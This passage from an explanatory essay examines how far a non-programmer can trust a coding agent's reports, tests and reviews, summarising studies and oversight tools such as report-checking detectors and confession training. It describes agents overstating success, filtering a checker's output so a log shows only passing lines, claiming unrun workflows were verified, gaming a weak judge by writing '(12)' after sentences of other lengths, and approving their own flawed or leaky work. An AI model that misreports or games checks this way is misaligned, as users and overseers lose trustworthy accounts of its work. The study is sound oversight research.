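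The 0.6 percent total also assumes that the user sees the scanner's findings directly. If the agent relays them, its misreporting affects those findings too, and the share of flaws that get through more than doubles to 1.3 percent, even though the scanner is the same.

### How much should a clean result count for?

The miss rate describes a check before anyone runs it. Once a check has come back clean, the teacher can use the likelihood ratio to work out how much more confident she should be. This is the probability of a clean result if the code is sound, divided by the probability of a clean result if the code is flawed.

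Suppose she is worried about one flaw, which lets students read each other's details, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her app has it. Her odds that the code is sound are then 1 to 1. If a check always passes sound code and misses the flaw 20 percent of the time, a clean result is 5 times as likely when the code is sound as when it has the flaw (1 divided by 0.2). This number is the likelihood ratio, and by Bayes' rule she multiplies her odds by it after a clean result. They become 5 to 1, an 83 percent probability that the code is sound.

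If an independent check of the same quality also comes back clean, she multiplies by 5 again and gets 25 to 1, or 96 percent. But the multiplier depends on how likely the new result is given that the earlier check was clean. If the new pass repeats the earlier one, it is certain to come back clean whether the code is sound or flawed, so the multiplier is 1 divided by 1, or 1. Her odds stay at 5 to 1, even after fifty more passes.

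A correlation of 0.5 falls between these two cases. The second check misses 60 percent of the flaws that the first check misses, so its clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 and raises the probability that the code is sound to 89 percent.

The ratio also shows how misreporting limits what repeated checks can add. With the invented figures above, and with checks that never raise a false alarm, a clean result from the model's third check has a ratio of 1.8. A fourth has a ratio of about 1.1, and later ones approach 1. The outside scanner's clean result has a ratio of 3.3, no matter how many times the model has approved the code. If an agent would write "all tests pass" whether or not the app works, that sentence has a ratio of 1 even the first time she reads it.

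### Where shared failures come from

Checks by one model can share several causes of failure, and each needs a different remedy.

One reason is that the checks share the same reading of the request. An agent that never thought of keeping students' bookings private will overlook the missing restriction in its review, just as it did in its code and tests. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that earlier work by Bishop identified ambiguities and omissions in specifications as an important source of joint failure. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes Knight and Leveson's result partly to ambiguity, but Knight and Leveson ruled that out. They had cleaned up their specification after an earlier experiment, and they traced the shared faults they described to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and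 numerical analysis. A clear request therefore helps, but it won't make the checks independent. It also helps if the teacher gives her own written expectations to whoever does the checking, because a reviewer that gets only the agent's summary of the request will inherit the agent's reading of it.

Checks in the same chat can also fail for the same reason, because the model reviews the code with its earlier reasoning still in context, including whatever led it to leave something out. Starting a new session removes that reasoning, but the model and its training stay the same, and so does the request if the user pastes it in again.

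Two checks by the same model may miss the same errors because both rely on the same training. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* says that programmers who share a training background, a programming language or reference materials tend to misread things in the same way. A model from another company may also make the same mistakes, since it may have learned from much of the same public code. Using a second model can still help. In a small experiment reported in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that two reviews by different models caught more planted errors than two by the same model, though the other model may simply have been the better reviewer. Checks that don't rely on a trained model, such as a scanner with fixed rules or a person who logs in as two students, have their own blind spots but are less likely to share the model's.

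The last cause is motive, meaning here anything that makes a model more likely to report success than the facts justify. If training rewarded a model for work that looks finished, a tendency to produce such work may also affect its tests, its review and its closing report. Neither rewording the request nor starting a new session with the same model removes this tendency, and a different model may share it if its training rewarded the same thing. The user needs at least one independent safeguard against it.

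## How often are a coding agent's reports about its own work wrong?

Most of the evidence comes from programmers who agreed to share logs of their sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of logs from coding agents working on public projects on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The developers had installed Entire.io, a tool that logs the user's requests, the agent's replies and the commands the agent runs, so researchers can compare what an agent reported with what it did. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions.

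For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) picked 500 coding-agent sessions at random and took one work report from each session that had one. They excluded reports that fell outside the study or that they couldn't classify, which left 435. One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and command records that came before it, and a second author checked the judgments. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24 percent), and three or more in 57 of them.

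"Unfaithful" covers more than proven falsehoods. Yang and colleagues used the label when the records contradicted a claim, but also when a claim went further than the records could support. In one session an agent tested a plugin by itself, with a stand-in for the program it belonged to, and then assured the user that it should start normally. That claim would have been unfaithful even if the plugin had worked, because the test hadn't covered the real program. (The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it.)

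So the 37 percent figure does not measure how often agents lie, or even how often their reports are proven wrong. It may also be too low, because the annotators left some claims unresolved for lack of evidence. A report whose only doubtful claims were unresolved counts among the 273 in which they found nothing unfaithful.

### Real work, overstated results

To find out which kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues used a different sample of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. Of the 339 claims they could classify, the agent overstated what its work achieved in 235 (69.3 percent) and misstated what it had done or when in only 13. The sample leaves out errors that users overlooked or agents didn't admit, which may be of other kinds.

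One user asked an agent to fix an app that kept reporting missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables at startup and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the app look for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the code only after the user objected, and found that the code was discarding every database instruction because each one began with a comment, a note for human readers. The agent had made the change it reported, but the change didn't create any tables.

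One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another uploaded a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for the previous version. A user who judges a report by its detail would probably have trusted both, since the tests and the health check were real.

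### What developers complained about

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. They combined an earlier release of the SWE-chat data with chat histories that developers had published using another logging tool, which gave them 20,574 sessions from between September 2024 and April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 searched the sessions for these episodes, and a second pass by the same model rejected almost half of the candidates as unsupported, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of those and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

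The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58 percent of the episodes. Only ignored instructions (38 percent) and misread requests (27 percent) were more common, and one episode could involve several problems. In a typical case, a developer asked the agent to check item by item that a task was finished, and the agent reported that all ten items were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

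This percentage is the share of complaints that involve misreporting, so it can't be compared directly with Yang and colleagues' 37 percent, which is the share of reports that contain an unfaithful claim.

Over the period, complaints became rarer per user message, but a growing share of them involved misreporting. That share could grow even if agents didn't misreport more often, because other complaints could have fallen faster. When Tang and colleagues separately analyzed agents built into code editors and agents that run in a command window, the share rose in both groups, but neither rise was large enough to rule out chance. Misreporting makes up 27 percent of complaints about command-window agents, compared with 20 percent for code-editor agents. Command-window agents became more common in the later months, which may explain part of the overall rise.

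Tang and colleagues suggest another possible reason. Training may reward working code and answers that look complete, while honest reporting is harder to measure and so harder to reward. If they are right, agents' code will improve faster than their reports about it.

### What a non-programmer would miss

Tang and colleagues count a misreport only if the developer noticed it and objected in the chat, and even programmers seem to leave many misreports unchallenged. Yang and colleagues began their search for admitted errors with 1,221 misreporting episodes from Tang and colleagues' study. If each episode came from a different one of that study's 5,785 SWE-chat sessions, developers challenged a misreport in 21 percent of them. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37 percent of reports, even though they checked only one report per session. The comparison is rough because the two teams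 defined the problem differently, and a developer may notice an error and fix it without saying anything.

A non-programmer would probably challenge even fewer. Neither study measured this, so it is an inference from how hard each error is to notice. Anyone can see that a restarted app shows the same error message. But in another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent had to give a set of database tables the same indexes, which speed up searches, whether the tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", although its code skipped the indexes for tables that already had a certain structure. Someone clicking through the app would have been unlikely to notice the missing indexes.

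Challenging a report also takes effort and some knowledge. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user (median three) and nearly 13 minutes of work by the agent (median under six). Some users helped the agent make progress by supplying technical evidence, such as the result of a fresh build, which a non-programmer might not know how to get.

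SWE-chat includes plenty of vibe coding, but not by people like the yoga teacher. In 41 percent of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code that the user kept. Even in those sessions, the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", Baumann and colleagues' term for someone who corrects the agent's output in detail. Users kept 65 percent of the agent's code when vibe coding, compared with 56 percent when they and the agent both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could mean either better code or less scrutiny. A scanner found 3.8 times as many new security flaws per line in vibe-coded work as in code that people wrote themselves, which gives some reason to suspect less scrutiny.

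Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* quotes OpenAI's documentation for the model, which says it is "important for users to supervise the agent's work", particularly on long tasks. This advice assumes that users can check the work.

### Outright cheating looks rarer

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, found much better behavior in a controlled test of fourteen configurations: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI as sold, and eleven models running in a shared program called OpenCode. Each configuration went through six scenarios three times. The agent got a small project and a one-line instruction, and could either do the job properly or take a shortcut that made the work look finished. A hidden check helped show which it had done.

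Each configuration had a job to finish in twelve of its eighteen runs. Codex and Gemini CLI twice took the shortcut and reported the job as done, but most configurations never did. Parikh also checked each agent's closing message against its command log for three faults: claiming that tests passed when the agent had run none, leaving out a destructive command, and barely describing its edits. Gemini CLI did one of these in five of its eighteen runs, Claude Code did in two, and most configurations never did.

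These results conflict less with Yang and colleagues' than they seem to. Parikh mostly counted blatant misreports, and false accounts of the agent's own actions were also rare among the errors Yang and colleagues classified. The agent that failed to create the database tables would have passed Parikh's log comparison, because it had made the edits it described.

The test was also small, with only twelve runs per configuration. An agent that cheats in 5 percent of such runs has a 54 percent chance of completing all twelve without cheating, so that rate is consistent with most configurations looking clean. A rate of 20 percent is not, because only about one configuration in fourteen would look clean. All of the projects were small too, whereas real sessions can last for hours and give an agent more to misreport.

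Agents differed more in the remaining six runs, where the user wrongly insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Claude Code and the models Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never went along without mentioning the contradiction. Codex went along without mentioning it every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash also did so every time in OpenCode, but only half the time in Google's own Gemini CLI. This silence could especially hurt non-programmers, who are more likely to be wrong about their own app and less likely to read its documentation.

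Newer models may also report obvious failures more honestly. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) describes second-hand a test in which Anthropic showed its models a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features, and asked for a summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent for the newer Claude Fable 5. But the article also describes a failure from Anthropic's everyday use of a near-final Claude Mythos 5. The model told a user that a rebuilt workflow was "verified end-to-end", although it had never run the workflow, which failed when the user immediately tried it.

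### Checking the report against the log

Software can compare an agent's report with the log before the user relies on it. Yang and colleagues built a tool for this, FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the claims in a report, compares each with the records of the work, and returns a verdict with the evidence for it. The researchers guided it with the kinds of error they had found in the admitted cases. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, alongside a baseline that simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims.

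The main measure was macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful claims that the tool flags. Macro-F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for faithful claims.

| | Simple request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 80.42% | 93.06% |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 40% | 13% |
| Flagged claims that were faithful | 21% | 9% |
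| Unflagged claims that were unfaithful | 10% | 3% |

The published figures imply that about a fifth of all the claims were unfaithful. A claim that FaithDetector doesn't flag is therefore much safer to believe than an unchecked one.

The log is the independent part of this safeguard because the software around the agent records the commands and their results. But the agent chooses which commands to run and can affect what they return. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a code checker but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". Without altering the log, the agent had ensured that it contained only those lines of the checker's output. The agent then reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

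Another model then compares the report with the log, so FaithDetector is a mixed safeguard. It can help if the model checking the report comes from a different company than the model that wrote it. About 69 percent of the SWE-chat data comes from Claude Code, and if Anthropic's models tend to overstate success, that wouldn't necessarily affect how OpenAI's model reads their reports.

FaithDetector's score measures how well it agrees with people who read the same records. If something important is missing from the records, both could be wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector. The tool also checks only the claims an agent makes. If the report on the booking page doesn't mention who can read students' details, the tool has no claim about privacy to check.

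Other attempts to have models check agents' claims have gone badly. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) gave five models transcripts of simulated customer-service agents, asked whether each agent had completed its task, and checked the answers against the state of the database. When shown one agent that had falsely claimed success and one that had succeeded, even the best setup identified the false claim no more than 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task was done. Advani's judges were older than GPT-6 Astra and gave one verdict on the whole task instead of checking each claim. Either difference could explain why FaithDetector did better.

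Advani also found that agents falsely claimed success in 45 to 47 percent of their failures at airline and retail tasks, but in only 3 percent of their failures at telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome. Only the telecom tasks worked this way, so something else about them may explain the difference. But if the customer's ability to check explains it, even a non-programmer could benefit from testing whatever she can herself.

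### Training a model to confess

A developer can try to train the model to write a more honest report instead of checking the report from outside. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can write a second report, called a "confession", after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on the task isn't penalized for admitting it.

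In one experiment, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was a weaker model that was bad at counting, and the model being trained learned to fool it by writing "(12)" after sentences that weren't 12 words long. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, think this happens because admitting a trick is easier than defending it. A judge that can't find a fault alone may still be able to confirm one that the model points out.

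OpenAI reports that, on average across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model had misbehaved in a hypothetical 20 percent of its answers, it would have failed to confess in 22 percent of those cases.

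OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realized its mistake. That is encouraging about deliberate deceit, but confessions are less helpful against the overstated success that Yang and colleagues found, since some of it looks like unnoticed error. The agent in the database case found its mistake only after the user objected, so an earlier confession would probably have repeated the false claim.

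A confession is still a safeguard that depends on the model's honesty, since the same model writes it. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the model may have information about its own reasoning that an outside reader lacks. But the model also brings the same misunderstandings to its original report and its confession. Training can change the model's incentive by rewarding it for admitting failure in the confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an add-on that stays switched off while the model does its main work. Training the reporter then can't affect that work, but the reporter still relies on the same underlying model.

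OpenAI calls its method a proof of concept and did not train it at large scale. In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues found that training generally made the model more likely to admit bad behavior, though results appeared to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. They also warn that a model may answer questions honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

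## What does it show when the model's own tests pass?

Even if an agent really ran its tests and they all passed, this shows only that the code produced the results specified in the tests. When the agent writes a test, it also chooses the expected result.

### The same mistake in the code and the test

The yoga teacher sells a ten-class pass for $100, and her app adds 10 percent tax. She asks the agent to make her app accept $10 vouchers. She means for the voucher to come off the bill after tax, so a student should pay $110 − $10 = $100. The agent's code subtracts the $10 before tax and taxes the remaining $90, so the student pays $99. The agent then writes a test for this case and calculates the expected price the same way, as $99, so the test passes.

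The agent can truthfully report that its test passed. The test would have failed if the code had added the tax twice, but it can't reveal that the agent misread the request, because the agent based both the code and the expected result on that misreading.

Extra tests don't necessarily help. A voucher for 25 percent off gives $82.50 in either order, so a test that uses that voucher passes whichever order the teacher meant. Researchers say a test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty code behave differently from correct code. The test detects the fault only if it also has the right expected result.

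| Voucher in the test | Agent's code gives | Teacher wants | Test expects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% off | $82.50 | $82.50 | $82.50 | Passes without triggering the fault |
| $10 off | $99 | $100 | $99 | Passes, although it triggers the fault |
| $10 off | $99 | $100 | $100 | Fails and so detects the fault |

### Tests written without sight of the code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often models write tests that detect faults in AI-written code. The researchers used three public collections of Python tasks, each with a written description, a correct solution and a set of tests. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek's V4-Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each wrote ten programs per task from the description. The researchers kept programs that gave wrong answers, but not those that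 crashed or failed more than half of the supplied tests. If several programs remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

Models then wrote tests in two settings. In one, the conversation contained the request and the faulty program, as it would if a user asked for tests once the code was finished. In the other, the model saw only the task description in a new conversation, as if the tests came first. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests written from the description alone, and all five models did better without the code.

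When a model can see the code, it seems to make little use of the description. In a related experiment, fault detection was 13 percentage points lower when a model saw both than when it saw only the description, and only another two points lower when it saw only the code. Asking the model to reason step by step, summarise the code first or double-check its tests didn't make up the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had to double-check them, compared with 4,374 when it saw only the description, but it detected fewer faults. Coverage, the share of lines of code that the tests run, was above 95 percent in most settings. A user could therefore have learned little about which set was better from the number of tests or their coverage.

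Non-programmers' requests are often vague, but hiding the code from the model while it writes the tests may still help them. On one of the collections, tests written from deliberately weakened descriptions, without the code, scored 11 to 14 points higher on fault detection than tests written from the full description and the code. But those tasks have fairly conventional answers, and no model can work out from a vague request when the teacher wants the voucher deducted.

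The 14 and 25 percent rates don't apply to all AI-written code. The researchers had removed the easy faults, the programs were small, and four of the five models are smaller, cheaper versions of their makers' best models. The difference between the two settings is more informative, because both used the same faulty programs.

### Why three quarters of the faults still got through

The choice of faults explains some of the misses. If a fault shows up on only a few inputs, a test has to use one of them to trigger it. The model also works from the same description as before and may misread it the same way again.

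Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, show how much bug detection depends on a test's expected result. They collected 6,066 hard-to-trigger faults from the same five models. Sets of AI-written tests, chosen for high coverage or a similar measure of thoroughness, triggered 32 to 39 percent of these faults but detected only 1 to 2 percent. The tests often used an input that triggered the fault but had the wrong expected result.

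The researchers then took the inputs that had triggered a fault, hid the code and asked the model to work out the expected results from the task description. In the best of twenty combinations of model and task collection, detection rose from 1 to 29 percent, although the tests had triggered 77 percent of the faults. Detection stayed below 14 percent in eighteen of the combinations. So models usually failed to give the correct expected result, even when they had an input that triggered the fault and no faulty code to mislead them. Hamidi and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the expected results.

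### Buggy code misleads models that didn't write it

A model that tests its own program might go wrong because it repeats its misreading of the task or because it assumes the code in front of it is correct. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, isolated the second cause using 318 buggy methods from 17 established open-source Java projects. A method is a named piece of code that does one job, and each buggy method had a corrected version. Eleven models wrote tests after seeing either the buggy or the corrected version, and the researchers ran every test on both.

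| Share of all tests | After seeing buggy code | After seeing corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| Assert the bug (pass on buggy code, fail on corrected code) | 3.84% | 0.46% |
| Expose the bug (fail on buggy code, pass on corrected code) | 2.98% | 8.51% |

A method meant to compare two pieces of text wrongly reported a difference when both contained "abc" but were stored in different formats. A model given this method wrote a test asserting that the two texts were different.

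About 94 percent of the tests that passed on buggy code also passed on the corrected version, so they hadn't reached the bug. Among the tests that passed on only one version, more than half passed on the buggy one if the model had seen buggy code, compared with about 5 percent if it had seen the corrected code.

Stronger models may not solve this. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, wrote more tests that exposed the bug than other models did when they were given corrected code. But when they were given buggy code, 4.61 percent of their tests treated the bug's wrong result as correct, compared with 2.94 percent for the other models. Perhaps a model that follows code more accurately is also better at predicting the wrong results that buggy code produces.

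Zhao and colleagues improved the tests by having the model first describe what the method was meant to do, then write tests from this description without seeing the code. The average number of methods for which a model wrote at least one bug-exposing test rose from 45 to 73. Giving the model both the description and the code helped much less. Even with the improved approach, the tests missed most of the 318 bugs.

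### Ten current agents on growing features

The two studies of AI-written faults used short programs and mostly small models. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on larger pieces of work. It divided 73 features from the histories of real projects into 263 stages, with two to ten stages per feature. At each stage, the agent extended its own earlier code to meet a written specification. Hidden tests then checked the result, but the agent wasn't told whether it had passed.

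The agent's last run of its own tests passed in 73.8 percent of stages. Of those stages, 52.7 percent passed the hidden tests for the new behavior, barely more than the 50.4 percent of all stages that did. Claude Opus 5.5, the best performer, passed the hidden tests in 68.6 percent of stages where its own tests had passed and 68.1 percent of stages where they had failed.

These percentages are enough to work out the likelihood ratio, or how much likelier passing self-tests are if the code is sound than if it is flawed. Take passing the hidden tests as the measure of sound code:

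- Sound stages that ended with passing self-tests: 0.738 × 0.527 / 0.504 = 77 percent
- Flawed stages that ended with passing self-tests: 0.738 × 0.473 / 0.496 = 70 percent
- Likelihood ratio: 77 / 70 = 1.1

If the teacher thought her app had a 50 percent chance of being sound, this result should raise her estimate to about 52 percent. Konstantinou and colleagues found similarly low detection rates for hard faults. If sound code always passes and the tests detect 14 percent of faults, sound code is about 1.2 times as likely to pass as faulty code (1 / 0.86). If the tests detect 25 percent, it is about 1.3 times as likely.

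Among stages that followed a failed stage, 24.5 percent of those that ended with passing self-tests also passed the hidden tests, compared with 22.6 percent of all such stages. The likelihood ratio is again about 1.1. The pass rate is so low mainly because agents built on faulty code, and in 95 percent of these stages they never noticed the earlier error.

The hidden tests were strict. In 18 percent of failed stages, they couldn't start, usually because the agent's code lacked a name the tests used or handled data in a different format. A user might not have noticed some of these mismatches. But the mismatches don't explain the other failures, and the specifications included most of the missing names.

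Wang and colleagues also found many cases like the voucher mistake. In 239 stages, the agent hadn't inherited an earlier failure, its checks covered every requirement and its last test run passed, yet the code failed the hidden tests. Faulty logic or a misread specification accounted for 54 percent of these cases. The lead researcher examined the first result the agent got wrong in each of 60 such stages. The specifications stated the correct result outright in 34 stages and implied it in 12, while the project's existing code implied it in the other 14. Testing a requirement therefore didn't ensure that the agent had understood it.

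A test that detects a fault helps only if the agent acts on the result. The last test run failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of those the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or already existed. It had checked this by running the same test on the earlier code in only 23 cases. Some of these dismissals were probably right, since 45 percent of the stages that ended with failing self-tests passed the hidden tests.

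### What self-written tests are still good for

A likelihood ratio of 1.1 applies to the final result, after the agent has already used its tests to find and fix mistakes. By then, sound and flawed code both tend to pass those tests, even if the tests greatly improved the code. None of these experiments measured how much worse the code would have been without the tests. But when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage, 50 percent of those whose checks covered every requirement passed the hidden tests, against 39 percent of those whose checks covered only some. The more thorough agents may also have been more careful in other ways.

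Self-written tests are good at catching crashes, because code that crashes fails a test even if the test expects the wrong result. Konstantinou and colleagues excluded crashing programs, so the low detection rates they found don't show that such tests miss crashes. Many other faults are also easy to trigger. Hamidi and colleagues discarded 43,272 of their 73,785 faulty programs because at least a quarter of the available tests triggered the fault.

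Tests can also catch later breakage. The test that wrongly expects $99 will still fail if a future change makes the pass free. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, examined more than 100,000 AI-written tests and found that coverage can help compare how well different models' tests catch future bugs, provided the present code is correct. When the code may already be faulty, coverage does not reliably indicate whether the tests will find the fault.

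A test with the wrong expected result also makes the mistake harder to fix. If the teacher later has the voucher rule corrected, the $99 test will fail, and an agent could take the correction for a new bug and undo it. When a test fails after a deliberate change, she should ask what result the test requires and decide for herself whether that result is right.

### When the expected results come from the user

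The teacher could have given the agent an example with a number: "A $100 pass with a $10 voucher should cost the student $100 in total." She can write this without knowing that the order of tax and discount matters in code. If the test uses her number, it fails on the agent's code, because the expected result no longer comes from the agent's reading of her request.

The example has to distinguish between the possible readings, and the 25 percent voucher would not. The agent can help find one that does, since the models in Hamidi and colleagues' experiments were much better at finding revealing inputs than at stating the right results. She could ask it for cases in which her request might mean two different things, and fill in the answers herself. None of these experiments tried this with non-programmers, so it is uncertain how well it would work.

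Putting the number in the request isn't enough, because Wang and colleagues' agents often got explicitly specified details wrong, and an agent can still rewrite a test that fails. The teacher can check the total without reading the code or trusting the agent by buying a pass with a voucher in the preview and seeing whether it comes to $100. This works for prices, class sizes and reminder dates because she knows the right answers, but she has no expected result for a rule she has never thought about, such as who may open another student's booking.

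## Does it help to have the same model, or another one, review the code?

The yoga teacher can't test for a rule she has never thought of, but a reviewer might think of it. Programmers review each other's code partly for this reason. She has no colleague who reads code, so her reviewer will be an AI model. She can ask the agent to review the code in the conversation where it wrote it, start a new conversation with the same model, or give the code to a different model.

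| Who reviews the code | What the reviewer still shares with the author |
|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | The request, the earlier reasoning and the model's training |
| Same model, new conversation | The model's training, and the request if the user pastes it in |
| Different model | The request if the user pastes it in, and any public code and text that both models learned from |

### Asking in the same conversation

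The easiest way to get a review is to type "check that for mistakes" when the agent has finished. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found that models tend to rate their own work too highly in this situation. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on patches, which are small changes to existing code, and on other actions such as sending an email. A model rated the same patch at different points in a conversation. In the neutral version, the user pasted the patch into a new conversation. In the others, the patch was the model's own previous answer, or the model wrote and rated it in a single answer.

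The projects came with tests that showed whether a patch worked, so the researchers could measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. They used AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, meaning that it rated a faulty patch above a good one in about 1 of every 100 pairs. This rose to about 8 in 100 (AUROC 0.92) when the patch was the model's previous answer, and to about 11 in 100 (0.89) when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same answer, mainly because it gave faulty patches higher ratings.

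The effect on decisions can be larger. Khullar and colleagues hid instructions to write insecure code in the comments of project files, and kept the patches in which the model had followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Shifts towards a harsher judgment were five to ten times rarer than shifts towards a more lenient one.

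The bias depends on whether the model actually wrote the code. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as its own earlier answers. In a new conversation, telling the model that it or another model had written a patch typically moved the average rating by less than half a point. So the teacher doesn't need to hide where the code came from, as long as she starts a new conversation. Letting the model reason more didn't reliably reduce the bias.

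This also affects how much to trust a review tool's advertised accuracy. A company might measure 0.99 when it tests its reviewer on other people's code, then sell the reviewer as part of an agent that reviews its own code, where it scores 0.89.

Khullar and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier in short exchanges, and the bias didn't appear in every combination of model and task. We can't tell from these results how strong the bias is after a current agent has worked for hours, but the teacher can avoid it in a few seconds.

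### Starting a new conversation

Reviewing work in a new conversation removes one source of error but may not uncover more flaws. Song tested this with 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. Each contained five planted errors. Song collected 900 reviews under ten sets of conditions. Claude found an average of 28 percent of the errors when it reviewed the work in the original conversation and 27 percent in a new one. The new conversation produced fewer false alarms, but the overall difference was small enough to be chance.

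Song's comparison isn't clean, because the reviewer in the new conversation also didn't see the original request. Song's result conflicts less with Khullar and colleagues' than it seems to. Song asked for a list of errors, and a model that grades its own work generously might still find faults when told to look for them. For reviews in the original conversation, Song also pasted the altered version into the user's message, so Claude wasn't judging its own previous answer.

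Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation was the only arrangement that did significantly worse than a new conversation. Only 21 percent of the problems it reported on the second pass matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real flaws that Song hadn't planted, but a user who can't read code would have trouble telling which.

Separate reviews by the same model also tend to miss the same things. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code changes that each contained a known security flaw. Anthropic's Opus found 73.8 percent of 260 flaws when it reviewed the changes directly. Opus 5.5 found 81.5 percent when it worked inside Anthropic's Defending Code harness, a program that organises the review. The harness review found 31 flaws that the direct review missed, and the direct review found 11 that the harness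 review missed, so both missed 37. Both would have missed only about 13 if their misses were independent. This is a correlation of about 0.55 in the formula for two checks.

The harness also found six flaws that every agent reviewing the code directly had missed, including agents from other companies. But its reports on those six listed 14 to 32 findings each. A programmer could work through such a list, whereas the teacher would probably have to ask a model which findings matter.

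OpenAI uses its own model to review code that the same model writes. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI produces more code than people can check thoroughly, and that nobody can assume the systems writing it are trustworthy. They recommend automated review as one monitor among several. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that the reviewer checks every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that more than 80 percent of developers' reactions to it are positive. That figure shows that developers find the reviewer's comments useful, but not how many flaws it misses.

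A model may gain less from reviewing its own draft if it checked the draft carefully while writing it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a second look helped Codex with GPT-5.5 but did little for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude had spent 86 seconds on each task, compared with 39 for Codex, so it may already have caught most of what a reviewer could find. In some cases, the reviewer also broke working code because it mistook the handling of a delicate special case for unnecessary code.

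### Bringing in a different model

Song's main result favours using a different model for the second set of reviews. In the first round, Claude's reviews in new conversations found 56 of the 150 planted errors. A second set of reviews by Claude raised the total to 64, or 42.7 percent. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the second set instead raised it to 85, or 56.7 percent. The 14-point gap is larger than chance would easily explain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 22 points.

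GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. On the pieces for which Song had complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52 percent of the errors and the mixed pair found 57 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the mixed pair raised the total only to 58 percent. Claude and GPT-5.4 also both missed 65 errors, compared with the 54 expected if they failed independently.

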